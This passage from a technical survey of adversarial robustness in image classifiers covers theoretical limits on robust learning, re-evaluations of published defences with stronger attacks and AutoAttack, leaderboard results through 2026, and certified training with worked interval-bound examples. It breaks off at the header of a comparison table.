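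The lower limit applies to every learner, including any that does better than averaging. In the proof, the attacker estimates $\theta^*$ from the training examples, then subtracts the estimate from inputs in class +1 and adds it to inputs in class −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples. The attacker can do this as long as no entry of the estimate is larger than $\epsilon$. With few examples, a typical entry has size $\sqrt n/\sigma$, and the largest of $d$ entries is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times that. The shift therefore stays within $\epsilon$ while $n$ is below about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\ln d)$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, this gives the lower limit.

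The result depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always exactly +1 or −1 before the attack. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

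These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, whose square root is about 55, but the formula doesn't give the amount of extra data a photograph classifier needs, because photographs don't follow the simple model.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

Even unlimited data may not help if the learner chooses its classifier in the wrong way. Learning theory starts from a class of allowed classifiers, such as all linear ones. A proper learner must output a member of this class, so any method that minimises robust training error over the class is proper. An improper learner can output something else, such as a majority vote among members.

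The VC dimension of a class, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of points to which its members can assign every possible combination of labels. In ordinary learning, if this number is finite, a proper learner that minimises training error will succeed given enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this does not hold for robust learning by constructing a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when some member of the class is perfectly robust on the data.

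A small version of the idea uses six widely spaced points, all with the correct label +1. Each classifier labels everything +1 except two weak spots, which lie near two different points, close enough for the attacker to reach. No two classifiers share a weak spot. The data come from only four of the points, chosen so that one classifier has no weak spots near them, and the learner has seen two of these four.

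The learner can pick a classifier that is robust at the two points it has seen, but that classifier must then have weak spots near two of the other four. Two of those four also occur in the data, and the training examples don't show which. Choosing at random among such classifiers leaves, on average, one of the four points that occur in the data open to attack. Seeing all four would solve this small problem, so Montasser and colleagues' full class contains a larger version of it for every possible number of training examples.

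A majority vote of any three of the classifiers solves the problem. Since no two share a weak spot, at least two of the three give the right label on every input, so the vote is always right. A proper learner can't output this vote, because the vote labels every input +1 and every classifier in the class has weak spots.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner of this kind works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. When some member of the class is perfectly robust on the data, the learner finds, for each small subset of the training examples, a member that resists every allowed attack on that subset. It then combines these members by boosting. Each round puts more weight on the attacked inputs that earlier members got wrong and adds a member whose weighted error is below one third. At the end, at least five-ninths of the chosen members are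 right on any given allowed change to a training example.

The vote's robustness also carries over to new inputs, because a small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct the vote. A classifier that depends on so few examples can't have just memorised the others. The number of training examples this requires may grow exponentially with the VC dimension for some classes of classifier, but for linear classifiers it grows roughly with its square.

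This is a formal guarantee of robustness on new inputs, which is more than the 2018 judgement allowed for, but the method is very different from adversarial training. It requires an exact robust fit on each subset, which nobody can compute efficiently for deep networks in general. The class on which proper learners fail rules out any general theorem that a small robust training error and a finite VC dimension are enough to guarantee robustness on new inputs. However, the class is artificial, so it doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training must fail on photographs.

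### When the data suffice but the computation doesn't

Some of the computational difficulty is already present in ordinary training. *Deep learning* (2021) notes that minimising ordinary training error is NP-hard for various natural families of neural networks, even when some network in the family fits the data perfectly. Robust training also has to find the worst attack. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that this is also NP-hard for some ReLU networks, a result it credits mainly to Katz and colleagues.

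Simpler classifiers can also be hard to train robustly. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for robustly training linear classifiers on data that no linear classifier fits perfectly, and shows that the algorithm is close to the best possible. It also proves that a limit on the change to each feature is harder to handle than a limit on straight-line distance. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) proves that robust learning is NP-hard for classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic function, even up to a certain approximation factor.

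Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked whether computational limits alone could explain why classifiers are so easy to attack. They constructed a task that a linear classifier can learn quickly if it doesn't have to be robust. A moderate number of examples also contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but any algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many averages to find one. Most standard methods work this way, including gradient descent, which averages gradients over examples. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, but it doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification.

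In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to every efficient algorithm by assuming that it is hard to recognise which numbers are squares modulo the product of two secret primes, a standard assumption in cryptography. One class consists of random bits, and the other of bits from a generator built on that product. An extra feature gives away the label, so ordinary classification is easy, but the attacker can overwrite that feature. Anyone who knows the primes can still tell the classes apart, but under this assumption, no efficient algorithm without them does much better than guessing.

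Degwekar and Nakkiran (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that whether the task has a classifier robust to large changes seems to depend on open questions in number theory. Assuming that some functions are hard to compute even on typical inputs, they built tasks that a classifier with unlimited computing time can solve robustly but no efficient classifier can. They also built two tasks for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. For one, they assumed only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For the other, they assumed that certain sums of bits are hard to learn from noisy examples.

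They also proved, in the other direction, that any task with this kind of obstacle can supply a cryptographic tool such as a one-way function. So if recognising photographs robustly were intractable in this sense, photographs would be a new source of cryptography. That would be surprising, but the surprise doesn't prove that an efficient method exists. All the tasks in these proofs are artificial and were designed to be hard.

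### Must robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a loss can be unavoidable. Their example has many weak features and one strong feature, like the data in Balcan and colleagues' later proof about cycling. In their example, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Averaging enough weak features gives an accuracy above 99%, but an attacker who can shift each one by twice its mean can make them all look as if they came from the other class.

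Consider any classifier that is at least 99% accurate without an attack. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can afford to be wrong on at most a fifth of these. When the strong and weak features disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The attacker now reverses the weak features on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it is right on at most 20% of these inputs, or 19% of the total. (Inputs where the strong feature is wrong can't raise this limit, because any gain there costs ordinary accuracy elsewhere.)

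A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear support vector machine trained on the worst-case loss learns to use only that feature, whereas ordinary training gives an accuracy below 1% under attack. More data would not help, because no classifier for this task is both robust and more than 99% accurate.

The usual reply is that real tasks are different, since people recognise photographs accurately and small changes don't fool them. If an accurate and robust classifier exists, the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from a shortage of data. In the simple model of Schmidt and colleagues, for instance, enough examples produce a classifier with at most 1% error even under attack. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people are sometimes less accurate than networks on standard benchmarks, possibly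 because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full datasets. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more training data can raise or lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, depending on the case. It also cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. A much larger dataset might still close the gap on photographs.

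A designer who has to give up some ordinary performance for robustness can limit how much. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) minimise the worst-case loss subject to a fixed limit on the ordinary loss. Methods such as TRADES combine the two goals in one sum, and standard learning theory then bounds only the sum on new data. If the sum is at most 1.0, for example, the designer can't tell whether the ordinary loss is 0.2 or 0.8. The constrained method has generalisation guarantees intended to cover both ordinary and worst-case performance.

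On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues reported accuracy above 85% on unaltered photographs and above 50% under attack. They still found a trade-off between the two. In further tests with two sizes of network, loosening the limit on the ordinary loss lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs and raised accuracy under attack.

### Numbers for a real network

Theorems about sample size can in principle give a figure for a particular network, but the figure is usually useless. One theorem by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn covers learners that choose from a finite list of classifiers by minimising robust training error. If the best classifier on the list has a robust error of $a$, then, up to a constant, the learner gets within $b$ of that error with

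$$n=\frac{a+b}{b^2}\,\ln(\text{number of classifiers})$$

examples. A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each can take $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and the logarithm of that number is about 222 million. To reach a robust error of 20% when the best possible is 10%, the formula asks for more than 4 billion examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem states how many examples are enough, so fewer might do, but it promises nothing at the size of real datasets. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum, including the worst attack on every example.

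A test set gives a much better estimate of the error on new data. For a fixed network and a fixed attack, a standard inequality shows that the error on 10,000 randomly chosen test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the error on all such images, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any number of weights, but only if nobody used the test images to choose the network, which is why Rice and colleagues urged researchers to use separate held-out images to decide when to stop training. The bound covers only the attack used in the test. If each correctly classified test image came with a certificate, the same calculation would bound the error under every attack in the perturbation set.

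## Stronger attacks on adversarially trained networks

The people who develop a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, and they can easily miss one that would succeed. Tests by outsiders can disprove a claim of robustness but can't prove it. If a paper claims that a network keeps 60% accuracy within a given budget, and someone finds allowed changes that reduce accuracy to 20%, the claim is false. If the outsider's attack fails, a better one may still succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one way past a defence, and a defender, who has to show that no attack works.

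### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knows the network's parameters, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Some of these included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

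Attacks designed around these obstacles defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the budget set in each original paper. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Multi-step adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), which was consistent with its developers' claims. The ninth defence, a related method that takes less computation and reuses attacks computed on another network, kept 15% at about half that budget.

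Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a network is masking its gradients. These include a one-step attack doing more damage than a multi-step one, and random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails even when it is allowed to replace the whole picture, since it should then always succeed. Mądry and colleagues had already run all these checks on their own network. Passing them is reassuring, but a network can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs.

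### Thirteen defences from 2020

In 2017 almost no developers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they selected, using well-known techniques. They had chosen the defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas, and they reported the results for all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness. The developers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

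Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adjusting it for the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to each defence.

In many cases, combining another defence with adversarial training worked less well than adversarial training alone, although several papers had claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. If a defence stops the simulated attacker from finding harmful changes, the network learns little from training on that attacker's results. The defence k-Winners-Take-All, for example, sets all but the largest signals in each layer to zero to scramble the gradient. An adversarially trained network with this component was 0.16% accurate under the re-evaluation's attacks, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Similar networks with ordinary adversarial training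 usually stay above 40%. Mądry co-wrote the re-evaluation, so he had an interest in this comparison, but the team published the code for all its attacks.

### A standard test

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment. It was built because having experts examine every new defence takes a lot of work. Two of the attacks are improved multi-step gradient attacks that set their step sizes automatically. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

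One of the gradient attacks replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of two gaps between class scores, which avoids a problem with very confident networks. Multiplying every class score by 100 changes no prediction, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But it may push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of cross-entropy to zero. The scaling doesn't change the ratio. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 with scores of 500, 300 and 100.

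Croce and Hein tested 49 networks with deterministic outputs. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and one 0.03 percentage points higher for the other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows some of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255 (very slightly less for TRADES).

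| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| One-step, random start | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| "Free" | 86.1% | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 85.3% | 58% | 53.4% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
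| Feature scattering (2019) | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation (2019) | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 92.8% | 58.6% | 29.4% |

The first six methods lost between three and five points. The last three, also forms of adversarial training, had scored higher than the method of Mądry and colleagues on both measures in their developers' tests. Under AutoAttack they lost 24 to 32 points and were less robust than that method. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone would not have revealed this, since their accuracy under it was still between 59% and 71%. Attacks aimed at particular wrong classes caused the large losses, which fits the later argument by Robey and colleagues that raising cross-entropy is a poor way to look for errors.

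On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, AutoAttack lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%. In a separate test, it lowered the robust accuracy of all nine randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

RobustBench has ranked networks by their results under AutoAttack since 2020. Its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), restricts entries to keep out defences that merely obstruct gradient attacks. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, so that researchers don't design defences around AutoAttack alone. If such an attack lowers a network's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that result next to the AutoAttack score.

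Some reported AutoAttack scores come from a reduced version of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and uses only a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard.

### The best scores now

In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classified 93.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but known attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 73.7%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026.

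On ImageNet, a very large network called ViT-g reached 71.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255 in 2024, and 83.9% on unaltered photographs, according to its developers. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, lists 62.1% and 78.8%, respectively, for a different design, Swin-L, with an added component called MeanSparse. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores aren't directly comparable, because the usual budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10.

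Robust networks now lose less accuracy on unaltered photographs than they used to. The ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.8% on these photographs, only about a point more than the best robust one. But Bartoldson and colleagues put the accuracy of the best ordinary networks at about 100%. *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust networks have narrowed the gap with ordinary ones, but that it is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. On that dataset, the top network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.2% of unaltered photographs and 42.7% of attacked ones.

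### Where the gains came from

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 73.7% for the 2024 record. TRADES and early stopping each brought networks to about 53%. Most of the remaining gain came with more training images and larger networks.

The leaderboard's entries for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) help separate these two causes. A 70-layer network scored 57.2% without extra images and 65.9% with them, so the extra images added almost nine points. A narrower 28-layer network scored 62.8% with extra images, so the larger network added about three.

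Researchers then added artificial images from generative models to the training data. In 2021 a 70-layer network trained with 100 million of these images reached 66.1% robust accuracy. Two years later a network of the same design reached 70.7% with 50 million images from a better generator. These gains are consistent with the finding by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

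Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, counting repeats, the equivalent of 10,000 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training set. They mixed one real photograph with every seven artificial ones, though another of their networks reached 71.7% on artificial images alone. One of their networks, less than a third the size of the previous record holder, scored 71.6%, about a point higher, with the same amount of computation.

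### What further scaling might achieve

To predict the effect of still larger networks and datasets, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. They then fitted formulas to the results. For artificial images of perfect quality, one of the formulas is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, which combines errors with and without an attack, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but nothing reduces $E$.

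According to this formula, extra computation is best used to increase $N$ and $D$ at roughly the same rate. Robust accuracy then rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. The best network needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates the trend to nearly a billion times more computation.

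The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a simpler one with no fixed minimum, and for one type of artificial image it predicted a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations. The two formulas with a minimum have it at 0.55 or 0.56 for the same images, which would make a loss of 0.50 impossible. The experiments used too little computation to show which prediction is right. The estimate of 90% is therefore less certain than the nearer prediction that progress by scaling alone will be slow and expensive.

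A small test with people gives some independent support for a limit. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked photographs that fooled the best network. Their average accuracy would be 90.5% if they classified all the other attacked photographs correctly. They were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked photographs than on the originals, so poor image quality doesn't explain all the errors.

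The team judged that 727 of the attacked photographs no longer fitted their labels. Some no longer showed any clear object. In others, the attack had made the object look like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without these photographs, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. So the usual perturbation set seems to include some changes that alter what a picture shows, and a perfect score may be the wrong goal. But three team members are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them.

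Since 2024, results have differed by dataset. As of June 2026, the CIFAR-10 record had stood for about two years. This is consistent with a prediction of slow progress, but fewer attempts could also explain it. The large ImageNet network, trained on more than a billion web images, beat the previous record by 11.4 points. Scaling may therefore help more on photographs larger than CIFAR-10's.

### Kinds of change absent from training

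All these scores are for attacks that limit how far each pixel value can move. Limiting the straight-line distance between the original and altered images allows different attacks. With a distance limit of 0.5, an attacker could change 100 pixel values by 0.05 each, which exceeds the per-pixel budget of 8/255, about 0.031. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 stays within the per-pixel budget but covers a distance of 1.74, well over 0.5. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so training on one omits some attacks in the other. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on per-pixel changes gave limited robustness to other kinds. Hardened tree ensembles showed a similar effect.

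Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), proved that resisting one kind of attack can unavoidably conflict with resisting another. Like Tsipras and colleagues, they used one strong feature and many weak ones, but with two attackers. In a simplified version of their example, the strong feature always equals the label, and one attacker can reverse it. The other can shift all the weak features just enough to make them favor the wrong label. A classifier can resist either attacker alone by relying on the features that the attacker can't change.

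No classifier can resist both attackers. If an attacker reverses the strong feature of an input from class +1, the strong feature becomes negative while the weak features still lean positive. Shifting the weak features of an input from class −1 produces exactly the same pattern, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of the classes. The same happens with the signs reversed, so the classifier's accuracies against the two attackers can't average more than 50%.

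Tramèr and Boneh also trained real networks on several kinds of change at once, using either the most damaging attack on each image or all the attacks. None was as robust to each kind as a network trained on that kind alone. On MNIST, training against limits on per-pixel change, straight-line distance and total change gave only about 50% accuracy because of gradient masking.

Later methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combines the three kinds of change at every step of the simulated attack. On CIFAR-10, this gave 47.0% accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of the three, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

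Some protection carries over to kinds of change not used in training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained on per-pixel changes and found that a small alteration to the network's first layers improved robustness to them, and improved it even more under the two limits not used in training. The ViT-g network from 2024 kept 70.4% accuracy under a limit on straight-line distance and 46.7% under a limit on total change. Those results depend on the budgets as well as the kinds of change, so they don't show that one kind is inherently harder to resist. They also don't measure robustness to rotations, blurring or other changes that none of the three limits describes well.

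### How far to trust the scores

Further attacks have barely lowered the leaderboard scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0% under AutoAttack in 2020, and RobustBench listed no lower result for it in April 2026. For eleven other networks, the developers combined AutoAttack with an additional attack, which lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. According to RobustBench, a new attack from 2024 lowered the score of the top CIFAR-100 network by 0.01 points.

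Most of these attacks follow gradients, so they could all be missing the same adversarial examples. On one small CIFAR-10 network trained for certificates, robust accuracy is provably at least 32.2%, and AutoAttack gives 32.6%, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 percentage points. Training for certificates may have made the network's adversarial examples easier to find, so the result may not apply to the leading networks.

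The record is much worse for networks with an added component. MeanSparse removes small variations in the signals inside a network that has already been adversarially trained. Another method adds a block that simulates a differential equation. The table compares each modified network with the network it was built on.

| Added component | Dataset | AutoAttack score without it | AutoAttack score with it | Lowest known score with it |
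|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record network | CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

In all four cases the component raised the AutoAttack score, but a better attack then reduced the score to below that of the original network. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat, because researchers try many changes and publish those that raise the score, including any that only hinder AutoAttack. MeanSparse's ImageNet figure of 62.1% deserves similar caution.

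*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey with its own testing tool, reports that a newer attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. This result needs checking because the survey misstates some of Croce and Hein's results. Small gains in attack strength on many networks would also matter less than a large gain on the leading network.

The years of failed attacks are good evidence that adversarial training makes networks more robust, and that AutoAttack scores for the ordinary method are close to the truth. They are much weaker evidence for a new component that has faced only AutoAttack. They don't prove a minimum level of robustness in either case. RobustBench lists no proven minimum for the leading CIFAR-10 network, so its true robust accuracy could be well below 73.7%, though the failed attacks make that seem unlikely.

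## Training methods that come with a certificate

Certified training can provide a proven minimum level of robustness, which failed attacks can't. It lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss from a simulated attack.

The calculation uses the gaps between the correct class's score and the score of every other class. If all the gaps stay positive for every allowed change, no attack can change the prediction. A verifier checks this by computing a lower bound on each gap. Certified training puts these lower bounds into the cross-entropy loss, as if one attack could reach all of them at once, so the computed loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss.

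### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, one layer at a time. Consider a two-class network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{score}=h_1-h_2-0.7.$$

A positive score means the network chose the correct class. For the input (0.6, 0.5), the hidden units are 1.1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.3. In this example, the attacker can change each input value by up to 0.1.

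1. The first input is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second is between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Their sum is between 0.9 and 1.3, and their difference is between −0.1 and 0.3.
3. After the ReLU step, $h_1$ is between 0.9 and 1.3, and $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is lowest when $h_1$ is lowest and $h_2$ is highest, which gives 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so the input gets no certificate, even though the lowest score any attack can reach is 0.1. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two values that cannot occur together. $h_1$ is 0.9 only when the first input is at its lowest, and $h_2$ is 0.3 only when that same input is at its highest.

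For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the general rule turns intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ into intervals with centres $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU step then applies to both ends of each interval. Computing the intervals for the whole network takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

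The error can grow with every layer. Suppose $a$ is between 3 and 3.2, and $b$ is between 1 and 1.2. One layer computes their sum, between 4 and 4.4, and their difference, between 1.8 and 2.2. The next layer recovers $a$ as half the sum of these two numbers and $b$ as half their difference. The value of $a$ hasn't changed, but its interval now runs from 2.9 to 3.3, twice its original width. After three such pairs of layers, the interval is eight times its original width.

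Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the interval bound can be weak for general networks but that suitable training changes a network until the bound is tight. In the example, a network that computes $\max(0,\,2x_2)-0.7$ also gives the original input a score of 0.3, but its interval bound, 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, is exact.

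The 2018 method raised the budget gradually over hundreds of epochs to keep training stable, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). It also moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the loss computed from the bound. Later researchers dropped that second transition, but Kaulen and colleagues found it crucial for good results.

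### Convex relaxation and exact verification

Convex relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how the hidden units depend on the inputs. The ReLU function has a bend at zero, which makes exact calculation hard. The relaxation replaces the bent line with a region bounded by straight lines that contains it. In the example, the input to $h_2$ is between −0.1 and 0.3, and over that range $h_2$ never rises above the straight line joining its two end values:

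$$h_2\le 0.75\,(x_1-x_2+0.1).$$

The score is therefore at least $0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.775$. This bound is smallest when both inputs take their lowest values, where it equals 0.05. Since that is positive, the relaxation certifies an input that interval propagation could not.

In 2018, Wong and Kolter published a training method of this type, and Raghunathan and colleagues separately published another. Both methods use duality, which turns the search for the lowest score into a companion problem in which every candidate answer gives a valid bound. Training can therefore use a quick, imperfect answer, and the bound still holds. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported that none of these methods worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. They also quoted a 2018 paper in which Wong and colleagues said that their training typically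 restricted networks so much that many weights became zero.

Exact verification finds the true worst case by treating each side of the bend separately. In the example, if $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the score is $2x_2-0.7$, which can't fall below 0.1. If $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, then $x_2$ must be above 0.5, and the score is above 0.3. The true minimum is therefore 0.1.

This took only two cases because only one unit could be on either side of its bend. Thirty such units can give more than a billion cases. Modern verifiers use a method called branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. They compute a quick bound first and split a unit into its two cases only if the bound isn't good enough. In the worst case, the time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the CIFAR-10 networks they had selected from those trained with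 one method, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change how the training methods compared.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Interval propagation, the loosest of the common bounds, has usually trained better networks than tighter bounds have, even though tighter bounds estimate the worst case more accurately. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to loose bounds being smoother and more continuous. Some relaxations, for example, bound a ReLU unit from below by either zero or the unit's input, whichever fits better. A tiny change in one weight can switch the choice and make the final bound jump, so the bound's gradient is a poor guide to the next training step.

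The other explanation is that networks adapt to interval bounds, as Gowal and colleagues found. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that training on other bounds does not tighten the intervals in the same way.

Tighter bounds sometimes give better results than looser ones. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and a tighter bound for the final scores. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned CROWN-IBP and pure interval training on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 60.9% certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier can prove safe. Pure interval training reached 69.2% and 56.0%. The two methods were much closer at 8/255.

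### Combining attacks with bounds

Interval training makes a network satisfy a very pessimistic bound, which limits what the network can learn. Hybrid methods relax this requirement by also using a simulated attacker. Balunović and Vechev computed a region containing the possible values at one inner layer, then searched for an attack inside that region, so only part of the network had to satisfy the pessimistic bound.

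Müller and colleagues' SABR finds an attack and then propagates intervals from a small box around it. In the two-unit network, an attack that lowers the second input to 0.4 reaches the worst score of 0.1. If the box around this attack is a fifth as wide as the full perturbation set and is shifted just far enough to fit inside it, the first input ranges from 0.58 to 0.62 and the second from 0.40 to 0.44. The interval bound over this box is 0.98 − 0.22 − 0.7 = 0.06, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1 than the bound of −0.1 from the full set.

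De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP instead takes a weighted average of two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.64 at the worst attack and 0.74 at the interval bound, so $\alpha=0.1$ gives a loss of 0.65. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary adversarial training, and $\alpha=1$ gives interval training.

A hybrid loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. The proof comes from an exact verifier that checks each image after training. If the heuristic attack simulated in training is weak, the network may be harder to certify, but the verifier still won't issue a false certificate.

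Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained "teacher" network to train a new one. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to imitate the teacher's internal signals. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and adds an interval loss. In one of their tests, reducing the weight of the interval loss raised accuracy both with and without an attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply as the weight fell further.

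### The accuracy cost

The table compares networks on CIFAR-10. All except the 2024 record network and SortNet are seven-layer convolutional networks of the same general design. A dash means there is no figure under AutoAttack.

| Budget | Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
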